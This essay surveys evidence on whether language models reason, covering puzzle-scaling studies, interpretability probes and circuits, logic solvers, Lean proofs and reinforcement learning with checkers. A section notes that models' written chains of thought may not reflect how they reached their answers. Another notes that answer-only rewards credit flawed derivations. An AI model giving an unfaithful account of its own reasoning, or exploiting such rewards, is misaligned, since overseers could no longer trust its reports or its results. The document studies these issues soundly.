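Making a puzzle larger while keeping its rules the same can show how far a model's skill extends. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, uses four such puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

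The models had to list every move needed to solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and a simulator checked the list. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than their ordinary counterparts on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

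Critics argued that the test measured something other than reasoning. Part of the criticism was clearly right:

- **Output limits.** Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and a list that long won't fit into the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution, so a model could only fail. The revised version leaves these puzzles out.

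Neither point explains the main result. Eight disks take only 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. In River Crossing, they already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Accumulated mistakes don't fully explain it either. A model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles and is equally reliable on every move should solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost none. The shorter chains of thought may be part of the reason. If the models had learned in training to give up on very long answers, that would be a real limitation, but not obviously a failure of logic.

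*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models were very accurate when asked instead to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. This shows that the models could produce the right procedure, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they might have remembered it. They also didn't have to carry out the moves themselves, which they had failed to do before.

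The comment makes a better point about difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs a huge number of moves, but each one is easy to choose. Logic-grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic have short answers that are hard to find. The answer is a table of who lives in which house and owns what, but six houses and six attributes allow (6!)⁶ possible tables, or about 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues, who released the benchmark, found in 2025 that accuracy fell steeply as the number of possibilities grew. The length of the answer therefore can't explain failure on large grids.

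Examining a model's moves can reveal more than its score. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were legal. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and it made more illegal moves before declaring the puzzle solved at move 63. Solving the puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six.

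No one appears to have published a repeat of Apple's experiment with the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is the October 2026 study of program execution, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy declined on longer runs but didn't collapse. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Systems that couldn't chain inferences probably couldn't do that, though these models could still lose their place in a long list of disk moves, as people do.

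### Whether code makes the difference

Like the tests on programs, these experiments don't compare models trained with and without code. The closest is the single-language training study, in which, after both models were fine-tuned on deduction, the one trained on web text did better at it than the one trained on Python.

Ozeki and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Two of their reasoning models have non-reasoning counterparts built from the same pretrained model, so code in pretraining can't explain differences between the two versions. The reasoning versions were often more likely to follow formal logic where it conflicts with everyday judgment, and this difference must come from later training. When prompted to use strict formal logic, though, the non-reasoning versions followed it about as closely. The later training seems to have affected when the models apply formal logic more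 than their ability to apply it.

*SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that putting syllogisms into formal notation can reduce the influence of their content on a model's judgments. If a model judges arguments more accurately in symbols than in English, it has some logical skill, but the skill doesn't fully carry over to ordinary language.

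## Examining the computation inside the model

All the tests so far infer how a model works from its answers. This inference can be wrong. BERT, for example, judged familiar deductions almost perfectly while relying partly on the number of rules in each problem. Researchers can also examine the network directly. They can read every number in an open model, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

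### Probes and interventions

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists make up the network's internal activity. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from this activity. For example, they could run a model on thousands of short programs like `x = 6 + 2`, record the activity at the end of each line, and train a probe to predict the value of x. If the probe also does well on new programs, the activity contains information about x.

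If a probe can recover the value of x from the model's activity, that is weak evidence that the model computed x, because the probe may have computed it instead. If the activity recorded only the characters `6 + 2`, a powerful enough probe could learn to add and output 8. The model might also compute 8 but not use it.

In an intervention, researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activity and observing the output. If they replace the activity for 8 with the activity for 4, and the model continues as if x were 4, then that activity was affecting the answer. Researchers usually do this by running the network on two slightly different prompts and copying part of the activity from one run into the other.

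### Program states that the text never shows

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to test whether a model can learn what programs do from text alone, which Bender and Koller had doubted. They chose Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid containing obstacles and markers. Their programs used only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The experiment went as follows:

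1. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random grids. The training text showed the five starting grids, the five final grids and the program. It never showed the grid partway through a run.
2. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token of this text. Given new starting and final grids, the model wrote a program that worked 92.4% of the time.
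3. While the model was writing each program, they recorded its activity after every command. They also ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot would be at that point.
4. They trained probes to predict three things from the activity: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle.

The simplest probe scored 63% and the most powerful one 82%, averaged over the three properties. In the second half of training, these scores and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together. The model can't have recalled all the states from its training data, because some of the test programs were shorter than any it had seen.

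Jin and Rinard also tested whether the activity contained only a list of the commands so far, from which the probe computed where they led. They kept the programs and the recorded activity but swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". They then worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that. If the activity held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones, since a probe can learn either meaning of "left" equally easily. Instead, they scored 1.7 to 5.9 points lower, depending on the type of probe. With a more drastic reassignment, in which "turn right" meant "move forward", for example, the drop was 6.2 to 12.4 points.

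These results suggest that the network represented something about the robot's real situation. But the drops are fairly small, and the best probe for the swapped meanings still scored 81%, so a powerful probe can evidently compute much of the answer on its own. The drastic reassignment also made the task harder, because the marker commands now turned the robot instead of leaving it where it was. The prompt also included the final grids, which give clues about the robot's real path but not about its path under the swapped meanings, and this may explain part of the gap.

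Jin and Rinard call the control an intervention, but it changed the meanings of the commands, not the network's activity. It therefore doesn't show that the model used the robot's position to generate the next command.

The experiment is still good evidence that formal text can give a model some representation of meaning. Bender and Koller thought a model would have to be equipped to interpret the starting and final grids, and this one wasn't. But it was a small model of a tiny language without loops or conditionals, and every program in its training data came with five worked examples. Most code on GitHub is very different. Keeping track of a robot also differs from judging what follows from a set of premises.

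### Circuits for propositional logic

Other researchers have looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a task. The components are usually attention heads. Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head moves information from some tokens to others.

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a search for the circuit behind simple deductions in three open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. A typical problem contained two rules (if A or B is true, so is C; if D is true, so is E), the facts that A and D are true and B is false, and a question about C.

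The model should write a short proof that begins with "A is true". If the question is about E instead, the proof should begin with "D is true". The researchers ran each model on both versions of the question and copied the activity of individual attention heads from one run to the other, to find which heads shifted the first word from A towards D.

Researchers found 13 important attention heads in Gemma 2 9B, working in four successive groups. The first group located the rule that ends in C, and the second carried this information to the point where the answer begins. The third attended to the relevant fact, and the fourth picked out the letter A.

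The researchers then let only these 13 heads respond to the real question and held all the other heads at their activity for the alternative question. The model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right letter. When they also held either the heads that locate the rule or the heads that pick out the letter at that activity, the preference switched almost completely to the wrong letter. The 27-billion-parameter model had similar groups of heads, along with some that responded to the words "and" and "or".

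This is more like following an argument than recalling one, since the letters are arbitrary and the heads find the rule before the fact. But the analysis covers only the first word of the proof, so it explains how the model selects a premise but reveals little about how it gets from there to the conclusion. The models also wrote correct proofs for only 70% to 86% of these short problems.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 11 rules of logic. Their prompts gave the truth values of A and B, defined C with a formula such as "not A or not B", and asked for the value of C. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity for one part of the prompt with an average, and found that the truth values mattered most in the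 early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. The order was the same when the formula came before the truth values, so it doesn't just reflect the order of the text.

Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems in which the model got both right. Mistral 7B did so for 35% to 40% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Many of its correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, so the results for the two stronger Qwen models deserve more weight.

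### Syllogisms and interference from word content

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a circuit for syllogisms that was less like textbook logic. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the correct continuation is C.

Some of the network's heads make B a more likely answer because B came after "A are" earlier in the prompt. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and another head then suppresses B, which leaves C as the most likely answer. Kim and colleagues describe this as a kind of error correction and point out that human experts would apply rules of inference instead.

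Suppressing the repeated letter gives the right answer here, but it could easily give a wrong one elsewhere. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", the repeated letter is again B, and a model that suppressed it and wrote C would have drawn an invalid conclusion. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the 15 forms that are valid even if some categories are empty, but not on any invalid forms, so we don't know whether it makes this mistake. Its accuracy was above 60% on only four of the 15.

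They also replaced the letters with words, which made some premises true ("All men are humans") and others false ("All people are blond"). Disabling the circuit made the model worse in both cases, so the circuit was still necessary. On its own, it restored most of the model's performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, which suggests that other heads were bringing in general knowledge.

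A further test changed only the subject of the argument, such as "pilots" in "all pilots are blond". The subject should not affect the model's preference for the right ending over the repeated term. Changing it had almost no effect on average when the terms were letters, but it weakened the preference considerably when they were words. The size of the effect with words varied a lot between examples.

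Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a more direct sign of interference in ten newer models. They took the average activity just before a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave them a direction in the network's activity that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true.

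The validity and plausibility directions were similar, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models studied most closely, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Comparisons between validity and unrelated concepts scored between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity could change its answer about an argument from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction could change its answer about whether a statement was true.

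This fits the models' behaviour. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 32B recognised every valid syllogism with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of the valid ones with an implausible conclusion. When Bertolazzi and colleagues adjusted the model's activity to separate validity from plausibility, the gap due to plausibility shrank from 35 points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

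Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect the overlap comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises. If so, formal text about arbitrary symbols might help separate the concepts, but they didn't test this.

### Variables and roles

To apply a rule such as modus ponens to any subject, a system needs something like a variable, which can stand for horses in one argument and triangles in another. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such variables in Llama 3 70B. They gave it patterns of random words, such as "pen lamp pen" and "sun door sun", followed by "cup road". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "cup". The model solved 95% of these problems.

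The researchers found that some heads in the early layers labelled the last word of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matched. Heads in the middle layers used these labels to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Heads in later layers looked up the word that currently had that label. Disabling any of these groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were disabled.

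The labels were not perfectly abstract, because the activity still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why an argument's content affects how models judge it. Completing a pattern also isn't deduction, since two examples never guarantee that the third will follow the same rule. But deduction needs variables too, and the result is good evidence that a network can develop them.

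Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where the variables come from. They trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns, then tried to switch the label inside the network from A to B. If the network relied on the label, its answer should switch too. The answer almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples and always switched in those trained on 100,000 or more. A larger vocabulary and more kinds of pattern also made labels more likely to develop. The network's design mattered much less, and even simple networks without attention developed labels.

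In another experiment, each word had the same role throughout training, so "pen" might always be an A. The networks still scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but switching the label barely changed their answers. They had learned which words were As and which were Bs. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed.

This suggests why code could help, since programmers use a name like `x` for different things in different programs. But Li and Webb's networks developed variables without any code. As in the experiments with brackets and sorted lists, abstract sequences were enough to change how the network worked.

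In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* reported on research by the Yale linguist Tom McCoy. He compared the symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, in which patterns appear only from a distance. The study is almost certainly *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026), though the news item doesn't name it.

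McCoy and colleagues start from the puzzle of how a network can represent each item's role in a sentence. Suppose a network represents P as 1 and Q as 2, and represents a sentence by adding up its parts. "If P then Q" and "if Q then P" would both be represented as 3, so the network couldn't distinguish them. One solution is to combine each item with its role. If the "if" role is (1, 0) and the "then" role is (0, 1), "if P then Q" becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2), while "if Q then P" becomes (2, 1).

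The general formula is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the list of numbers for an item and rᵢ is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b convert the sum into the form that the network uses.

The researchers fitted this formula to the activity of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three sentence-rewriting tasks. They then replaced the model's activity for each problem with the numbers from the formula. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task, so the formula captured nearly all the information the model needed about the problem.

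The formula also let the researchers make precise edits to the model's internal activity. When they replaced the 3 with an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, the model's answer changed from −14 to −34, as it should. They could also change which function a Python program called, or move the word "polite" from the tourists to the economists in a sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90% of the time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the network is approximately but not exactly symbolic.

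This is some of the best evidence that a language model represents the structure of a problem and doesn't just associate words. However, the study doesn't explain how the model gets from that representation to an answer. A good representation is clearly not enough for valid inference, since GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right before its internal activity was altered.

### Shortcuts and the limits of depth

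A network may also reach the right answer by a different route from the one a person would expect. Suppose a light is off, and each instruction is either "press the switch" or "wait". After "press, wait, press, press", the light is on. The obvious method is to go through the instructions in order and update the state each time:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after instruction t, σₜ is that instruction, and δ is the rule for updating the state. Computer scientists call a system like this an automaton.

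A quicker way is to count the presses and check whether the total is odd. A transformer can do this in a single layer because attention can add up information from every position at once. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that every automaton with a finite number of states has a shortcut. A network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs. For example, two presses cancel out, while a press and a wait amount to one press. It then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten.

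These shortcuts are logical if the network carries them out correctly. But when Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a variety of automata, the shortcuts the networks learned tended to fail on sequences of unfamiliar lengths. A model can therefore do very well on a test while using a method that fails on longer problems.

Shortcuts are useful to a network because its depth limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. A layer can process all positions in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer before it. A network with 25 layers therefore computes each next token in 25 rounds, whether the problem has ten steps or a thousand.

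This doesn't matter for the light switch, because counting takes only one round. But suppose someone keeps rearranging five cups and the network has to track where each one ends up. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can do this for sequences of every length. The proof assumes that two classes of computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which was the standard conjecture at the time.

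*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a related limit in a network trained on a multi-step symbolic task. The network worked on parts of the problem in parallel and stored intermediate results at particular tokens, but its depth limited how far this process could go.

A chain of thought relaxes the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the network runs through all its layers again to choose the next one. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every move, it only has to work out one move at a time, and the number of steps can grow with the length of the text. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states and concentrate on the most recent ones, the networks easily learned the step-by-step method.

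This probably partly explains why reasoning effort affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the program execution tests. The model may encode the rules of Python equally well in both settings but, without writing out intermediate steps, have too few rounds of computation to apply them all.

### Whether the written steps are the steps taken

Chen and colleagues, citing research from 2023 and 2024, note that the explanation a model writes in its chain of thought need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same point in the title of their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

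A tester could check whether the model uses its written steps by changing one and letting it continue. In the omelette problem, the tester could change "84 eggs in four weeks" to "96 eggs". If the model answers 8 dozen, it was using the written number. If it still answers 7, it may have worked out the answer separately or noticed the error and corrected it.

The limit on depth gives some reason to expect that a model relies on its written steps more for hard problems than for easy ones. It can often answer an easy question in a single pass through its layers, so the steps it writes may be an explanation added to an answer it already had. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model can't reliably solve it without using the text in some way, though it might use the text differently from how a person would read it.

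Bertolazzi and colleagues found that language models reached better verdicts when they wrote out their steps. With a chain of thought, the effect of plausibility on Qwen2.5 32B's verdicts fell from 35 points to 10. But across the models they tested, the directions for validity and plausibility inside the network overlapped about as much as they did without a chain of thought.

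## Separating the model's work from that of an interpreter or proof checker

A model can write formulas, a program or a proof and pass them to other software, which does the deducing, calculating or checking. Whether the result shows that the model reasons depends on which steps the model did itself.

### Translating for a logic solver

A logic solver is a program that takes premises in formal notation and works out what follows from them. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translated each problem into such a notation and a solver did the deduction. In one problem, Karen watches every popular Netflix show and downloads exactly the Netflix shows she watches, and she hasn't downloaded *Black Mirror*, which is a Netflix show. GPT-4 translated these sentences into formulas. A solver can derive from formulas like these that *Black Mirror* isn't popular, so GPT-4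 didn't have to make that deduction.

The model did have to get the formulas right. Suppose it had to translate this question: "If Socrates was a horse, he was warm-blooded. He was warm-blooded. Does it follow that he was a horse?"

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Horse → Warm | Warm → Horse |
| Second premise | Warm | Warm |
| Does "Horse" follow? | No | Yes, by modus ponens |

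The wrong translation is well formed, and the solver's proof from it is valid, but the proof is about a different problem, in which being warm-blooded makes Socrates a horse. The system as a whole has affirmed the consequent, even though the solver made no error. Pan and colleagues found a similar error by GPT-4, which translated "below" as if it meant "above" and gave the solver the constraint Dan > Eve.

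This table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy with chain-of-thought reasoning and with a solver. The last column shows the share of its translations that the solver could run.

| Test | Chain of thought | With solver | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (invented categories) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter (generated rules and facts) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
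| FOLIO (written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 did better without the solver. All its translations ran, so syntax errors didn't cause the wrong answers. The most likely cause is formulas that didn't match the meaning of the original sentences.

The AR-LSAT score combines answers from the solver with answers from chain of thought, which the system fell back on when a translation wouldn't run. The solver ran on about a third of the questions and got 60% of those right, which accounts for only 20 of the 43 points.

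Pan and colleagues also let the model revise its formulas after reading the solver's error messages. On FOLIO, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that were executable from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on the executable ones slipped from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can reveal a missing bracket but not a conditional written backwards, which is still a well-formed formula.

Solvers helped most with long deductions. On ProofWriter, the advantage over a chain of thought grew from 7.1% on problems that required no deduction to 39.4% on the deepest ones, presumably because extra steps make a problem harder to solve but not much harder to translate. *LINC* (2023), which also paired language models with a logic prover, found that the system's mistakes differed greatly in type and frequency from those of a chain of thought. A model's score with a solver is therefore a poor guide to how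 well it deduces by itself. The score does measure something relevant to logic, since a good translation has to capture what "if" and "only if" mean.

### Writing a program for an interpreter

In program-aided prompting, the model writes a program that solves the problem and an interpreter runs it. For the omelette question, the program might be:

```python
eggs_per_week = 3 * 7
dozens = eggs_per_week * 4 / 12
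```

The model has worked out that a week has seven breakfasts and that converting eggs to dozens means dividing by 12. The interpreter does the arithmetic and returns 7. If the model had written `3 * 5` instead of `3 * 7` in the calculation, the interpreter would have returned 5 without raising an error.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the interpreter contributes. OpenAI's Codex solved 65.6% of the GSM8K word problems with a chain of thought and 72.0% by writing programs. When the researchers replaced numbers in the problems with much larger ones, accuracy fell to 23.1% with a chain of thought but only to 61.2% with programs. Larger numbers don't change which operations a problem needs, so many of the chain-of-thought failures must have been calculation errors.

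They also had Codex predict the output of its own programs without the interpreter, and it solved only about 23% of the ordinary problems. Codex could plan a solution far better than it could carry one out, and the 72% score measures Codex and the interpreter working together. The gap should be much smaller for recent models, which can predict the outputs of short programs almost perfectly.

Planning the program is still the model's own work, and it involves inference from the question. A tester can examine the planning separately by grading the program before running it. Coding agents run their programs, read the errors and try again, so the tester should also count their attempts. A program that works on the first attempt is better evidence of planning than one that works on the twentieth.

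### Writing a proof for Lean

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. Lean verifies that the proof is correct, and its built-in procedures can fill in routine steps, but for a difficult theorem the writer has to supply the argument.

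A Lean check guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement in the Lean file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

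A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone fixed the problem with zero but accidentally required a and b to be equal, the statement would be true and have a short proof. Lean would accept that proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem. This is the same kind of error as the backwards conditional about Socrates.

Sometimes the Lean code openly covers less than the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains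 that Lean accepted a proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture, but the accompanying papers cover infinitely many.

Within those limits, the checking is very valuable. OpenAI retracted three of the October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

A Lean proof is weaker evidence about who had the ideas. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes using AI to translate a 145-page paper he co-wrote into Lean, which took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of code. Anthropic has generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people first proved in the 1990s. Writing these files takes inference, because published proofs skip many steps that Lean requires. But human mathematicians had already found the main arguments, and Lean can flag each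 step that fails. A long formal proof may therefore be much weaker evidence that a model can discover arguments than a page of prose containing a new one.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Language models produced new arguments in 2026, and these are the strongest evidence that they can reason. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which follow from the local smoothing conjecture.

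Memorisation can't explain this result, because there was no proof to memorise. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing only in two dimensions, in 2019, and did not prove Kakeya in three dimensions until 2025. An overlooked general proof of local smoothing in the training data would have contained both results, which specialists had been working on for decades. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the key was a newly constructed partial differential equation.

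The model's contribution is worth checking for each result, because people have overestimated it before. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As Live in the Future (2026) recounts, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that were already in the literature.

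In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, Bloom co-signed a paper explaining the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were familiar but their use on this problem was apparently new. The model relied on what it had learned, as a human mathematician would, but it still had to find a combination of known results that led to the conclusion, and the training data couldn't supply that combination.

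Disproofs are especially useful evidence that a model does more than reproduce what mathematicians tend to write. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggests that people made little progress on the unit-distance problem because they believed the conjecture. A model that merely imitated their writing would have tended to favor the conjecture too. In this respect the result resembles success on the tests with changed rules, where a strong prior also favors the wrong answer.

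Lucky guessing with a strict checker isn't a plausible explanation for long proofs. If a proof has 50 steps and ten reasonable-looking options at each, there are 10⁵⁰ candidates, and a checker that only accepts or rejects them would be of little use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result in the October release took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of computation on average. There was some selection between problems, since the model solved 372 out of about 4,000 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), but mathematicians also usually fail on these problems.

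People contributed to some of the finished work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier release in August, says the model generated the arguments and people then used the model to prepare the manuscripts. Mathematicians also cleaned up the unit-distance proof. This work made the arguments clearer and more convincing, but the model had found the central ideas.

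### Where formal syntax came in

OpenAI's model produced the proof of local smoothing in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The model also refuted the exponential time hypothesis in prose first, on 16 October, and OpenAI completed the Lean version on 17 October. The hypothesis is a widely believed assumption about how hard it is to tell whether a logical formula can be made true. The Lean versions of the ten results in August also came last.

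This suggests that Lean was used to check these proofs, not to discover them. The order of the finished documents doesn't prove this, because a model could try out small pieces of an argument in Lean or Python before writing anything up. However, models can solve difficult problems without such help. Posts in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* say that the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad used no tools, code or Lean.

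A system can also find proofs in a formal language, though using one is apparently not necessary. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad by searching for proofs in Lean, after people had translated the problems for it.

The argument from what models write therefore slightly misidentifies the evidence for reasoning. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A new proof of a hard theorem is very good evidence that a model can do this, and it would be just as good if the model had written it only in English and experts had checked it. Lean makes us more confident that the steps are valid, but it is likely that the model worked them out because the proof is new.

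None of these results shows that training on code produced the ability. OpenAI says that the unit-distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Such a model learns from code, mathematics and ordinary prose, and is then trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

### Checkers as teachers

Code and formal proofs can also improve a model in a way that doesn't depend on reading them. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt. For a programming problem, the program checks whether the code passes a set of tests. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one, or Lean checks a whole proof. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

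DeepSeek uses a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are over the whole group. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model gets two of eight attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the text in the correct attempts and lowers it for the rest. If all eight attempts are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

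Training a model with feedback from an interpreter or proof checker is a different causal route from having it read code. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that someone else wrote. With feedback, it learns from its own attempts, which the interpreter or proof checker checks. These attempts can be entirely in English.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek applied this kind of training directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. The training rewarded correct answers and use of the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model's chains of thought became much longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps.

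The model had the same pretraining when it scored 15.6% as when it scored 71.0%, so code in pretraining can't explain the difference. The code may have been necessary for the gain, but DeepSeek didn't test that by starting from a model that had never seen code.

Rewarding only the final answer also has a weakness, because an attempt with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a valid derivation. Lean avoids this by checking every step, and DeepMind used it to check proofs when training AlphaProof.

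### Whether the training creates abilities

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If the abilities were already there after pretraining, code is one of the things that might have produced them.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, independently of the others, then

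pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 80%, pass@256 barely changes. On this measure, the training has made the model more reliable without extending what it can solve.

DeepSeek had noticed this pattern in its DeepSeekMath models in 2024. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found it in many more models. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. In another comparison, on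 the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved four that its trained version never solved, and the reverse never happened. The training seems to have narrowed the range of approaches that the models tried.

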